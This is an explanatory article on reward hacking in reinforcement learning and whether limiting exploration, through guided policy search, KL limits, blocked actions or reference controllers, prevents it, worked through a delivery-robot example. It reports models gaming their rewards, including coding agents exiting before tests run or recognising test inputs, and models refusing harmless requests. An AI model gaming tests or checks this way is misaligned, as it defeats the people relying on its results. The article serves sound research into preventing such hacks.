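# Constraining exploration in reinforcement learning to prevent reward hacking

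## How a learner finds a reward hack by sampling

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and an update makes high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers use reinforcement learning to control robots, play games and train language models to write code. The scoring rule is nearly always a stand-in for a goal that is harder to write down. For example, average speed might stand in for smooth traffic, or the share of tests passed for working software. Sometimes the program finds behaviour that scores well but does badly on the real goal, which researchers call reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the best-known case, a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track.

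The program finds a reward hack by trying it, so an obvious remedy is to control what it tries. Designers can let a planner choose the actions during training, penalize the program for departing from behaviour they already trust, or block its access to part of the environment. Whether any of these methods works depends on how each trial changes the program.

### From rollouts to a gradient

At each step the learner is in a state s and takes an action a. Its policy π(a | s), usually a neural network with parameters θ, gives the probability of each action in each state. A rollout τ is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one sampled run. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes language models in these terms, with the prompt plus the text so far as the state, the next token (a word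 or piece of a word) as the action, and a complete answer as the rollout. The learner is trained on a proxy reward. It never observes the true reward, which would express what the designers want.

Write R(τ) for the total proxy reward of a rollout and p(τ) for its probability under the current policy. The quantity to raise is the expected reward J, the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all possible rollouts. Only p(τ) depends on θ, and the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

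∇J = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ).

Nobody can sum over every possible rollout. The learner draws N of them from its own policy and averages:

ĝ = (1/N) Σᵢ (R(τᵢ) − b) ∇log π(τᵢ).

Here log π(τ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions taken. The environment's randomness drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on θ. The baseline b, typically the average reward, reduces noise in the estimate without changing its average. This policy gradient estimator is called REINFORCE, and most of the algorithms now in use build on it.

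The exact gradient includes every possible rollout, weighted by its probability, but the estimate includes only the N rollouts that the learner samples. A rollout that is never sampled contributes nothing to the estimate, however large its reward. Zhao and colleagues raise this as a problem for safety training, because a rare bad output loses probability directly only when it is sampled. For the same reason, a learner that never samples a high-reward hack is never rewarded for it.

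### Three routes

Suppose a delivery robot chooses once among three routes. It makes one delivery on route A and two on route B. On route C it makes none, but it passes a faulty sensor that logs ten. The proxy reward counts logged deliveries, and the true reward counts real ones. The policy has one adjustable score per route and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials.

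For a one-step choice like this, the exact gradient for each route's score is the route's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*). The average proxy reward at the start is 0.9 × 1 + 0.099 × 2 + 0.001 × 10 = 1.108.

| Route | Starting probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Exact gradient | Exact gradient with C blocked |
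|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | −0.0972 | −0.0893 |
| B | 0.099 | 2 | 2 | +0.0883 | +0.0893 |
| C | 0.001 | 10 | 0 | +0.0089 | none |

Route C's reward is five times B's, but the gradient pushes B's score up ten times as hard because it weights each route's advantage over the average reward by that route's probability, and C's probability is tiny. A learner that follows the exact gradient therefore moves to B first. When the probabilities reach 0.1, 0.899 and 0.001, C's probability is falling even though its score is rising, because B's score rises faster and the three probabilities must sum to one. As A disappears, B's advantage shrinks to nothing while C's stays near 8, so C eventually takes over. Mei and colleagues prove that the exact softmax gradient always ends at the action with the highest reward, though slowly when that action's probability gets small along the way.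 The true reward here climbs from 1.098 to nearly 2 and then drops to 0, while the proxy keeps rising. Skalse and colleagues point to the same pattern in published training curves, where true and proxy reward improve together until the true reward suddenly collapses.

A real learner has to estimate the gradient from samples. The chance that 64 rollouts all miss route C is 0.999 to the power 64, about 94%. A typical batch that misses it, with 58 A's and 6 B's, gives an estimated gradient for C's score of about 0.00001 (with the baseline at 1.108), compared with an exact value of 0.0089. If C comes up once in the 64, the estimate is about 0.139, sixteen times the exact value. The two cases balance out on average, but C's score barely changes for many batches and then jumps, and each jump makes another more likely.

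Across 100 such batches, or 6,400 rollouts, the chance of never sampling C falls to about 0.2% if its probability stays at 0.001. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, with any constant learning rate, the sampled version of this update converges with probability one to the action with the highest reward, provided that no two actions tie. If that action is C, the robot will converge to it given unlimited training. However, the theorem doesn't specify how long convergence takes, and a training run is finite.

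Work on language models has mostly treated this finite-budget effect as a problem. A softmax policy gives every possible answer some probability, but *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes correct answers so unlikely that no realistic number of samples would include them. According to *MInTRL* (2026), training on a finite number of the learner's own rollouts behaves as though reward existed only where the samples reach. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes the loss of valid but unsampled alternatives to the requirement that probabilities sum to one, which lowers their probability as that of sampled answers rises. The same effects can keep a learner from picking up a reward hack, but only if it happens not to sample the hack.

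*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured how much luck matters in practice, using 325 training runs of two small language models on coding problems with known loopholes. It recorded the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. Runs with more rollouts per prompt (from 16 to 64) reached that step earlier, as the arithmetic above would predict. The starting rate of hacking did not fully determine the timing. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that step, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different times. The order of the training problems and the learning rate also affected the timing.

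If route C is blocked, the remaining probabilities rescale to about 0.901 and 0.099, the gradient points from A to B, and the learner settles on B, where the proxy and true rewards are both 2. The simplest argument for limiting exploration is that, as in this example, it can lead the learner to the best available outcome without anyone repairing the sensor.

### Where the argument leaks

Each route in the example has a score of its own, so learning about B says nothing about C. Neural networks are not built like that. Their behaviours share parameters, and an update that raises the probability of a rewarded rollout also shifts rollouts that nobody drew. To first order, one update with learning rate η changes the log-probability of an unsampled rollout τ′ by

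η (1/N) Σᵢ (R(τᵢ) − b) ∇log π(τ′) · ∇log π(τᵢ).

If the gradients of τ′ and of a well-rewarded τᵢ point in similar directions, τ′ becomes more likely without ever having been sampled. Suppose that B and C share a parameter, so that their scores always rise together and the ratio of their probabilities stays at 99 to 1. By the time B has displaced A, the policy takes route C 1% of the time, ten times as often as at the start, even though the learner has never sampled it. A barrier used only during training would hide this increase until the barrier was removed. If training continues without a barrier, the chance that a batch of 64 contains the hack is now about 47%, up from 6%.

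*SimHack* offers some evidence that this happens with real models. Deng and colleagues built a simulator in which outcomes on one coding problem can change the model's behaviour on others, and fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model. For training recipes not used in the fitting, its predictions of the median step at which hacking took over had an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five actual runs of the same recipe. This evidence is indirect because the error measures the accuracy of the whole simulator, not just the term for effects between problems.

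The other leak comes from learned value estimates. The estimator above uses rewards that the learner actually received, but many algorithms add a second network, the critic, that predicts future reward. In PPO, the critic mainly grades the actions in the sampled rollouts. Other methods use a critic to estimate the value of any action in any state, tried or not, and then push the policy toward the actions it rates highly. In these methods, an untried action does enter the gradient, with a guess in place of a reward. If such a critic extrapolates from A and B and values route C at 5, C's score gets a positive gradient of about 0.0039 before the robot has ever gone that way. Such guesses can be badly wrong exactly where the learner was kept from going. Learned models of the environment have a related weakness. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when policies can vary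 freely, an inexact model will almost always rank some pair of them in the wrong order.

### What counts as a hack

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Take a set of policies Π and two reward functions, and write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for a policy's expected total under each. The pair is hackable relative to Π if there are two policies π and π′ in the set with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

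Moving from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. "Always A" and "always C" are such a pair. A proxy can omit part of the true reward and still be unhackable. In one of their examples, a robot should clean three equally important rooms, and rewarding it for only two of them is unhackable if its policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean. Rewarding it for only one is hackable, because cleaning that room then earns more than cleaning the other two, even though cleaning two rooms is better.

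Their main theorem applies to any policy set that contains an open set, such as the set of all policies that give every action some chance. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from the trivial case of a reward that never varies. This is because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair. If two non-constant linear functions don't increase in the same direction, there is some direction in which one rises and the other falls, and an open set contains policies that differ in that direction. Keeping only the policies with near-optimal proxy reward doesn't help, since that set also contains an open set. Finite sets of policies always have a non-trivial unhackable proxy, with a small exception that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*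 later pointed out.

Fencing off the forbidden actions leaves a smaller problem, and the theorem applies to that problem too. Blocking route C works because the proxy and the true reward agree on A and B. If the permitted region is large and the proxy does not agree with the true reward throughout it, hackable pairs remain inside.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts any inversion, including those that no training run would come near. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Still, they conclude that preventing hacking in practice requires limiting the set of possible policies or controlling the optimisation, unless one gives up optimising rewards altogether.

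Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, begin instead by asking why anyone chose the proxy. They answer that it tracked the true reward on behaviour the designers had in mind or had data about. They represent that behaviour by a reference policy and call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. From this definition, they also derive a lower bound on true reward for policies that stay close to the reference.

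With the robot's starting policy as the reference, the correlation between logged and real deliveries is about 0.64, so the log qualifies as a proxy. The log is hackable because the policy that maximizes it, always choosing C, earns a true reward of 0, while the reference policy earns 1.098. A designer who checks the log against real deliveries on 64 sampled trips has about a 94% chance of finding perfect agreement.

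Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation has the same structure. A few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers, the proxy is average speed, and the true reward is negative total commute time. Under ordinary driving, the two are correlated. Cars trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramp, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the reference policy to about −57,380. Human drivers rarely stop permanently on an on-ramp, so the correlation gave no information about what would happen if they did. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the correlation broke down in all five environments they tested.

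The two definitions can disagree. A robot that takes B three-quarters of the time and C otherwise has a proxy reward of 4 and a true reward of 1.5. Its proxy reward is higher than that of "always B" and its true reward is lower, so the two policies are a hackable pair under the older definition, from Skalse and colleagues. Under the newer one, from Laidlaw and colleagues, the robot is not yet reward hacking, because 1.5 is still higher than the reference policy's true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) connects the two by applying the older definition to a set of two policies, the reference and the one that maximizes the proxy reward. The older definition seems better for asking what could go wrong, and the newer one for judging whether a training run was worth doing.

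### Hacks outside the region and hacks inside it

Neither definition separates hacks that the designers could have blocked with constraints from those they could not, and this distinction matters most for constrained exploration. A hack lies outside the intended region if it needs states or actions that the designers would have ruled out had they thought of them, and inside it if every step is permitted and only the scoring is at fault. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning researchers, sorts its failures along similar lines. In some, the system broke the intended constraints of its environment, and in others it did the task as literally specified without doing what anyone wanted.

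Banning specific operations prevents some coding hacks but not others. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a training environment with two loopholes. A program can exit before any test runs, or it can recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs. Banning the exit call prevents the early exit. Recognising an input takes only an ordinary conditional statement, which legitimate programs also need, so no simple list of forbidden operations will prevent it.

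Some hacks are ordinary actions. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models learned to refuse harmless requests because the reward was lopsided, and no designer would forbid all refusals. In another experiment, a model answered questions about charts and was rewarded only for the format of its answers. Reward rose 4.7-fold and accuracy 1.1-fold. Since accuracy did not fall, this is wasted optimisation more than a hack in the strict sense, but it happened entirely within well-formed answers.

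The robot's problem becomes one of this kind if route B earns a true reward of 0.5, perhaps because the parcels arrive damaged, and everything else stays the same. With C blocked, the learner still moves from A to B and its proxy reward still rises to 2, but its true reward falls from about 0.95 to 0.5. The learner hacks the reward while obeying the constraint. Strictly, Laidlaw and colleagues would not call the log a proxy here, since it now correlates negatively with true reward on the permitted routes. But in a region with thousands of behaviours, the overall correlation can be positive even if it includes a case like this.

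### Four places to intervene

The estimator averages a reward over rollouts that the learner produced, and designers can intervene in four ways. They can let a guiding controller drive the robot down route B while the learner learns to take it, but the rollouts then no longer come from the learner's own policy, so the formula needs correcting. They can subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, though B would score higher than route C only if the penalty on C exceeded the penalty on B by more than 8. They can forbid C and replace it with a permitted route before the robot sets off. Or they can let the robot take C and leave that trip out of the average.

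A controller that avoids the hack, or a barrier that covers it, prevents it from occurring during training. Penalties and screening allow it to occur but are meant to keep the learner from benefiting. That difference may not matter much for a language model in a sealed test environment, but a robot or an agent with access to real systems can cause damage by performing the hack even once.

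## Guided policy search with an optimised controller

Guided policy search is a family of robot-learning methods in which a controller, rather than the learner, chooses what to try. This matters for reward hacking because a learner comes across hacks by trying things. A trajectory optimiser, an algorithm that works out a good sequence of actions from one particular starting situation, solves the task several times, and a neural network learns to copy the solutions. Researchers developed the method to save robot time and avoid poor local optima, not to prevent reward hacking, so its value as a defence depends on details they chose for other reasons.

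Robotics researchers usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. The cost c(s, a) of taking action a in state s is the proxy reward with its sign flipped.

### From guiding samples to a shared objective

Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun introduced the method in *Guided Policy Search* (2013). A trajectory optimiser generated good rollouts, called "guiding samples", which the learner used in its policy search alongside its own. Because the guiding samples did not come from the learner's policy, the algorithm gave each one an importance weight that depended on how likely the learner was to produce it. This was a problem because even good rollouts got almost no weight if the current policy was very unlikely to produce them, so they had almost no effect on learning.

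In a second paper from 2013, Levine and Koltun, in *Variational Policy Search via Trajectory Optimization*, removed the weights and had the optimiser adapt to the learner instead. At each iteration the optimiser minimises the sum over the rollout of

c(s, a) − log π(a | s).

The second term is large when the learner is unlikely to take the action, so the optimiser searches for rollouts that perform well on the task and that the learner can nearly produce already. The learner then fits these rollouts as it would labelled examples. In a simulated walking task with a policy network of only five hidden units, this version found a working gait, but both importance-weighted versions failed.

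The optimiser in these methods needed a known model of the robot's dynamics. Levine and Abbeel (2014), in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*, estimated the dynamics from rollouts instead. Montgomery and Levine (2016), in *Guided Policy Search via Approximate Mirror Descent*, later wrote down the problem that most of these methods share. Take N starting situations and give each one its own local controller pᵢ. Then

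minimise Σᵢ Σₜ E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] under pᵢ, over θ and p₁, …, p_N,

such that pᵢ(aₜ | sₜ) = π(aₜ | sₜ) for every controller, state, action and time step.

If the constraint held exactly, the controllers' average cost would approximate the network's. The generic algorithm works towards that point by repeatedly improving each controller on a modified cost, training the network on the controllers' rollouts, and changing the modified cost to push the controllers and network closer together. The last step is necessary because copying alone guarantees little over a long rollout. Small errors take the robot into states where no controller ever acted and the network has not learned what to do.

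### One iteration

In Levine and Abbeel's version, each iteration starts by running each local controller a few times. A controller draws its action at time t from a Gaussian with mean Kₜsₜ + kₜ and covariance Cₜ. The matrix Kₜ and the vector kₜ together encode a planned motion and how to correct deviations from it, and Cₜ sets the amount of random exploration. Each time step has its own values, so the controller can follow a complicated motion even though each step's rule is linear.

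The algorithm next fits a model of the dynamics to these rollouts. For each time step, it uses linear regression to model the next state as a linear function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise. A handful of rollouts is too few for ordinary regression in a system with many joints, so Levine and Abbeel add a prior fitted to data from other time steps and earlier iterations. The prior cuts the number of rollouts needed by a factor of four to eight.

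With the model in hand, the algorithm improves the controller by solving

minimise E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] under p, such that KL(p(τ) ‖ p̄(τ)) ≤ ε,

where p̄ is the previous controller. The fitted model is accurate only near the rollouts it came from. Without the limit ε, the new controller could go far outside that region and end up in unstable, costly states. Both controllers act in the same environment, so the dynamics cancel from the ratio p(τ)/p̄(τ), and the divergence between whole rollouts reduces to a sum over time steps of the expected divergence between the two action distributions.

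A multiplier η turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with the modified cost

c(s, a)/η − log p̄(a | s).

A large η keeps the new controller near the old one. For each value of η, a linear-quadratic regulator finds the best controller by working backwards from the last time step. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the total future cost is quadratic in the state, so the best action is linear in the state. This linear function gives the new Kₜ and kₜ. The new covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the future cost with respect to the action, so the controller explores most in directions where the modified cost changes least. A search over η, which usually takes a few passes, brings the divergence close to ε.

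Finally, the network learns to imitate the controllers at the states they visited. When both are Gaussian, this mainly means minimising the squared difference between the network's mean action and the controller's, with more weight where the controller's variance is low. The algorithm then raises the penalty for any remaining difference between them and starts again.

Guided policy search never updates the network with the REINFORCE gradient. The proxy reward affects the network only through the controllers' actions, so training does not directly reinforce a hack that no controller performs. The network also never has to run on the robot during training, which Levine and Abbeel consider a notable safety benefit because an untrained network can be unstable.

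### Setting the limit against the learner

Montgomery and Levine simplify the algorithm by changing the reference point of the KL limit. Their controller stays within ε of the learner's current policy instead of the previous controller:

minimise E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] under pᵢ, such that KL(pᵢ(τ) ‖ π̄ᵢ(τ)) ≤ ε.

Here π̄ᵢ is a linear-Gaussian approximation to the network around the rollouts of controller i. The controllers minimise only the task cost, with no separate penalty for disagreement. Each iteration makes a bounded improvement to the network's current behaviour, then projects the result back onto the behaviours the network can represent. Mirror descent, a general optimisation method, follows the same pattern. If the dynamics are linear, the cost quadratic and the imitation problem convex, the correspondence is exact and the learner improves at every iteration. A neural network breaks these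 assumptions, so the projection becomes approximate.

The change also lets the algorithm collect rollouts with the network instead of the controllers. Doing so gives up the safety benefit, because the network's mistakes would then happen on the robot.

### How far the learner can drift from its guide

Suppose a controller never enters a forbidden state. The network that copies it might still do so, and Montgomery and Levine's analysis puts a limit on how often. For each time step, let εₜ be the largest KL divergence, over all states, between the controller's action distribution and the learner's. Their lemma bounds the total variation distance between the distributions of states that the two visit:

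D_TV(p(sₜ), π(sₜ)) ≤ 2 Σₜ √(2εₜ).

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, so it can't exceed 1. The proof compares the two policies action by action. At step t they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − √(2εₜ), and they are in the same state as long as all their earlier actions matched. Once their actions differ, the proof assumes that the total variation distance between their state distributions is 1.

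With ten steps and εₜ = 0.0001 at each, the bound is 0.28. If the controller never enters a forbidden state, the learner has at most a 28% chance of being in one at any given step. With εₜ = 0.01 the bound is 2.8, which is uninformative because every pair of distributions satisfies it. The proof in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016), another version of the same paper, supports a bound half as large, which is still 1.4 in the second case. Longer tasks need much closer agreement between the learner and the controller. At 20 commands per second, five seconds of motion is 100 steps, and the bound as stated in the lemma falls below 1 only if εₜ is under about 0.0000125.

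A second lemma extends the result to costs by showing that the learner's total cost is at most the controller's plus terms proportional to √(2εₜ) and to the largest cost available. The argument depends only on the maximum cost, so it would work equally well for the true reward. But Montgomery and Levine call the bound very loose and report that optimising it directly makes learning very slow. The lemma also depends on the largest divergence over all states, while the algorithm limits an average over the states that the controller visits, so a network could match its controller closely along the usual path and behave quite differently a short distance away.

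### Results on robots and in simulation

The method learns quickly. Levine, Wagener and Abbeel (2015), in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*, trained a PR2 robot to stack tight-fitting Lego blocks, put rings on pegs, fit the wheels to a toy aeroplane, insert a shoe tree and screw caps onto bottles. Training a single local controller took 20 to 25 rollouts per task. This took about ten minutes, of which the robot was moving for three or four.

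Levine and colleagues also trained two neural networks, each from four local controllers. The Lego network succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts at the training positions and in all 25 attempts at new positions, which were in the easier interior of the base. The ring network succeeded in all 20 attempts at the training positions and in 24 of 25 at new ones. At first, the ring network had learned to recognise which of the four training positions it was in and to ignore the peg's exact location, which was enough to copy the controllers on the training data. They fixed this by moving the peg slightly on each trial. A network trained by imitation can therefore learn a shortcut even when the controllers it copies do the task properly.

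*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) extended the approach to networks that use camera images, for tasks such as hanging a coat hanger on a rack and fitting the claw of a toy hammer under a nail. According to Montgomery and Levine, guided policy search trained vision-based networks with nearly 100,000 parameters in under 200 episodes, whereas direct reinforcement learning might need orders of magnitude more episodes.

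Montgomery and Levine compared their version with an earlier one on two simulated tasks. In one, an arm inserts a peg into a hole at a known position. In the other, the local controllers have the hole's position but the network does not, so the network has to search for the hole. The table gives mean success rates over ten runs, with standard deviations, after twelve iterations, which take 540 rollouts in the first task and 240 in the second.

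| Method | Who collects the rollouts | Peg | Blind peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Controllers | 74.4% ± 19.3 | 82.5% ± 16.1 |
| Mirror descent, classic step rule | Controllers | 83.3% ± 11.4 | 95.0% ± 10.0 |
| Mirror descent, global step rule | Controllers | 84.4% ± 15.1 | 85.0% ± 22.9 |
| Mirror descent, classic step rule | Network | 90.0% ± 11.6 | 85.0% ± 20.0 |
| Mirror descent, global step rule | Network | 87.8% ± 13.6 | 85.0% ± 12.2 |

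Both step rules adjust ε by comparing the predicted improvement over the previous network with the improvement achieved. The "classic" rule measures the achieved cost on the new controllers. The "global" rule measures it on the newly trained network, so ε also shrinks when the network fails to reproduce the controllers' behaviour. Every mirror descent variant finishes with better performance than the earlier version, though the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. After nine iterations on the blind task, the earlier version performs as well as the best mirror descent variant.

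Success in both tasks means that the peg finishes within 0.06 units of its target. This tests how well the method optimises a sensible cost, but it can't show what happens when the cost is faulty, because low cost and success are nearly the same thing here.

### The controller shares the proxy

The argument against using guided policy search as a defence comes from its formulas, not from an experiment. The controllers minimise the same cost as the learner, so if a hack lowers that cost, it counts as an improvement and the network will learn it from the controllers.

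A guide of this kind may find hacks sooner. Levine and Koltun recommend trajectory optimisation because it discovers low-cost regions much more easily than random exploration, and a hack is a low-cost region. In the delivery robot example, most batches of 64 sampled trips miss route C, but a planner that optimises the delivery log and has an accurate model of the faulty sensor can compute that C scores ten. Levine and Koltun also multiply the cost by a factor that starts high and shrinks over the first 50 iterations. While the factor is high, the objective mostly reflects a policy's best rollouts rather than its average ones, which would favour a rare hack with a very good score.

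The KL limit restricts how far the controller moves in each iteration, not how far it moves in total, because the reference is reset to the latest controller each time. Levine and Abbeel point out that solving the limited problem repeatedly in this way minimises the expected cost. They present this as an advantage, which it is when the cost function is good.

Small steps add up in the delivery robot example. Suppose its controller has the correct logged score for each route, the learner copies the controller perfectly, and ε is 0.01. The best update under the limit multiplies each route's probability by exp(R/η), where R is the route's proxy reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

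| Iteration | Probability of route C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.108 | 1.098 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.182 | 1.113 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 1.320 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 1.531 | 1.095 |
| 12 | 54.8% | 6.02 | 0.54 |

After twelve iterations the robot takes route C on most trips and makes half as many real deliveries as at the start. The twelve limits add up to 0.12, but the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is 3.1. Small divergences grow roughly with the square of the distance moved. For a Gaussian controller with fixed noise, k steps in the same direction, each at the limit ε, produce a divergence of k²ε from the starting controller. Measuring from the learner's policy instead of the last controller makes no difference in this example, because the learner has copied the controller.

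The limit ε can also grow. Levine and colleagues adjust it by comparing the fall in cost that the fitted model predicted with the fall that the robot achieved. They multiply the old limit by the predicted fall and divide by twice the shortfall, so if the model predicted a fall of 10 and the robot achieved 9, ε increases fivefold. This rule detects errors in the dynamics model. A hack whose effect on the proxy cost is easy to predict produces no such errors, so the steps towards it get longer.

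The limit does keep the search local. The linear-quadratic regulator uses the shape of the cost around the current rollouts, so it moves downhill from where it starts. If a ridge of higher cost separates the starting behaviour from the hack, a controller that takes small steps will probably stay on its own side. The starting point then matters a great deal. Levine and Abbeel started their simulated walker from a demonstration because learning to walk from scratch was too hard. A demonstration of trusted behaviour could also keep a controller away from a hack if the ridge exists. To be sure that it does, the designers would need to know the shape of the proxy cost between the two behaviours, and with that knowledge they could probably have fixed the cost.

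Some later variants weaken this protection by making the controller a better optimiser. *Combining Model-Based and Model-Free Updates for Trajectory-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2017) follows the linear-quadratic update with a second one, based on the part of the sampled cost that the quadratic approximation missed. That part could include a narrow fault in the cost that a quadratic would smooth over. *Path Integral Guided Policy Search* (2016) uses the same kind of sample-based update for opening doors and for picking up and placing objects. It also draws new random instances of the task at each iteration, which improves generalisation but gives the controllers more situations in which to come across a fault.

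In the PR2 experiments, Levine and colleagues specified the behaviour they wanted through the cost function. They penalised the distance d between points on the object and their targets with the function d² + log(d² + 0.00001), because d² alone penalised small misalignments too little. For bottle caps, they added a term that encouraged the wrist to spin at a set rate. On its own, that term would reward spinning the wrist without turning the cap. For the shoe tree, the user supplied an extra waypoint so that the robot wouldn't place the tree on top of the shoe. Here a person had anticipated a bad solution and changed the objective to exclude it, which a KL limit couldn't have done.

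### Local minima and guides that disagree

*LVIS* (Deits, Koolen and Tedrake, 2018) describes two pitfalls of guided policy search. Trajectory optimisation can get stuck in local minima, particularly when a robot makes and breaks contact with its surroundings. There may also be more than one best behaviour, in which case separately optimised rollouts may not form a coherent policy.

A network trained to imitate several controllers may act in ways that none of them would, even if every controller is safe. For example, two good controllers might steer a robot around a pillar, one to the left and one to the right. If the network can't tell the two situations apart and minimises squared error, it learns the average action and drives into the pillar. Penalising disagreement between the network and the controllers should help, since it pushes the controllers towards behaviour that one network can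 reproduce, but the problem may remain until they reach it.

Deits and colleagues avoid the problem by training a network to predict the cost-to-go, the total future cost from a state under the best possible control, instead of the actions. Going left and going right have the same cost-to-go, so the training examples no longer conflict. They use mixed-integer optimisation, a global method, to escape local minima. It searches over possible combinations of contacts and keeps upper and lower bounds on the best cost. They stop each search after three seconds and penalise the network only for predictions outside the bounds. For a simulated humanoid, only 3.2% of the searches came within 1% of the optimum in that time. Even so, the resulting controller kept the humanoid balanced after a much wider range of pushes than a standard linear-quadratic controller did, partly by reaching for a nearby wall.

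They also trained a network to copy the actions from the same searches. On a simpler balancing task, the network succeeded from only a few starting velocities and had a higher cost than the alternatives in nearly every case. This is weak evidence against guided policy search itself. The network copied mostly finished searches on that task, but nothing adapted their solutions to what it could reproduce, as guided policy search would have done.

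A local minimum that keeps a controller near a demonstrated behaviour may prevent it from finding a better way to do the task, or it may prevent it from finding a reward hack. Global optimisation removes that barrier in either case. Choosing actions by a learned cost-to-go also brings back the critic's problem with states that training didn't cover.

### What would restrain the controller

One option is to stop early. In the table above, true reward peaks after the first iteration and is below its starting value by the third, while the proxy reward rises throughout. The designers therefore cannot tell from the proxy when to stop, and need an independent check, such as following up a sample of trips to see whether a parcel arrived. If they make such checks, the KL limit helps by giving them time to notice the change. A check of 100 trips has about an even chance of including a trip on route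 C after the first iteration, and about a 99% chance after the third. Without the limit, an optimiser with the correct scores would switch to route C entirely in a single iteration.

The designers could instead measure the limit of 0.01 from the starting policy at every iteration. The controller would then stop at the first row after the start, with route C at 0.7% and a true reward of 1.113. This prevents the collapse but gives up nearly all the available improvement, since always taking route B would earn 2. Penalties for departing from a reference policy involve the same trade-off.

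The remaining option is to give the controller its own objective. A planner that minimises driving time to the customers' addresses doesn't use the delivery log, so the log can't lead it to choose route C. A learner that only copies this planner doesn't optimise the log either. Designers can also use a motion plan to define both the reward and the sampling distribution, so that the learner earns reward for progress along the plan and starts its rollouts near it. Route C then earns no reward, even though the sensor is still faulty.

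Most of that protection comes from replacing the proxy. The designers now depend on the planner's objective and map, and if either is wrong, a learner that follows the plan closely will reproduce the mistakes. The learner is also unlikely to do much better than the planner unless it also trains on another reward. If that reward is the delivery log, the learner's updates will again favour route C whenever it samples that route, and the planner will have to keep correcting it.

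## Reference controllers that share control with the learner

A planner with its own objective can keep a learner away from a hack only while the planner still has some control of the robot. Most designs give the reference controller most of the control at first and reduce its share as training goes on, because the learner is meant to outperform it. The designs differ in what triggers this handover. If the proxy reward triggers it, a learner that has found a hack gains control just as a learner that has improved would.

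### A correction added to a fixed controller

The simplest arrangement leaves the controller as it is and learns a correction to its output. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, write the combined action as

a = π₀(s) + f_θ(s),

where π₀ is the fixed controller and f_θ is a neural network. The network's last layer starts at zero, so at first the robot does exactly what the controller would do. Because π₀ does not depend on θ, it drops out of the derivative of the action, and training works even if the controller is hand-written code with no gradient of its own.

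The controller therefore limits the learner only by setting its starting point. In the experiments, every action lies between −1 and 1, and a correction in that range can cancel anything the controller proposes. No term in the training objective keeps the correction small, so this limit starts to weaken with the first update. Silver and colleagues postpone that update by training the critic alone until its error falls below a threshold, since a bad critic could make a good controller perform worse. Performance still dropped below the controller's success rate early in training before it recovered.

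Sharing control gives good results when the reward is good. Silver and colleagues tested six simulated manipulation tasks with imperfect controllers. One controller, designed to push a block with normal friction, succeeded about 45% of the time on a slippery block, and adding a learned correction raised this to 100%. In a task where a robot with noisy sensors had to drag a block with a hook, the correction raised success from about 15% to about 80%, while learning from scratch failed. They also tried using the controller only to choose some of the exploratory actions, without learning a correction to it. On the noisy hook task, this began to succeed only after five million simulator steps.

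In five of the six tasks, the robot earned a reward only when the object was at its target, so a policy that scored well had completed the task. If the delivery robot starts with a controller that always takes route B, its exploration begins near B, and it may not find the faulty sensor on C for a long time. Once it does, the updates will enlarge the correction until it overrides the controller. Silver and colleagues say that a poor controller's output can serve merely as "hints", a fair description because the controller does little to restrain the learner.

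Designers could permanently cap the learner's correction, but that wouldn't directly limit where the actions lead. A robot that holds a heading one degree off course is 17 metres to the side after a kilometre, unless the controller steers it back.

### A blend that shifts towards the learner

Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, average the two actions instead of adding them. Their method, RL-AR, uses

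a = β(s) a_reg(s) + (1 − β(s)) a_rl(s).

The action a_reg comes from a model predictive controller. At each step, this controller uses an estimated model of the environment to plan a sequence of actions that minimises a cost while keeping the predicted states within safety limits, then carries out the first action. The action a_rl comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning algorithm that can train on actions other than its own. A small network called the focus module supplies the weight β for each state.

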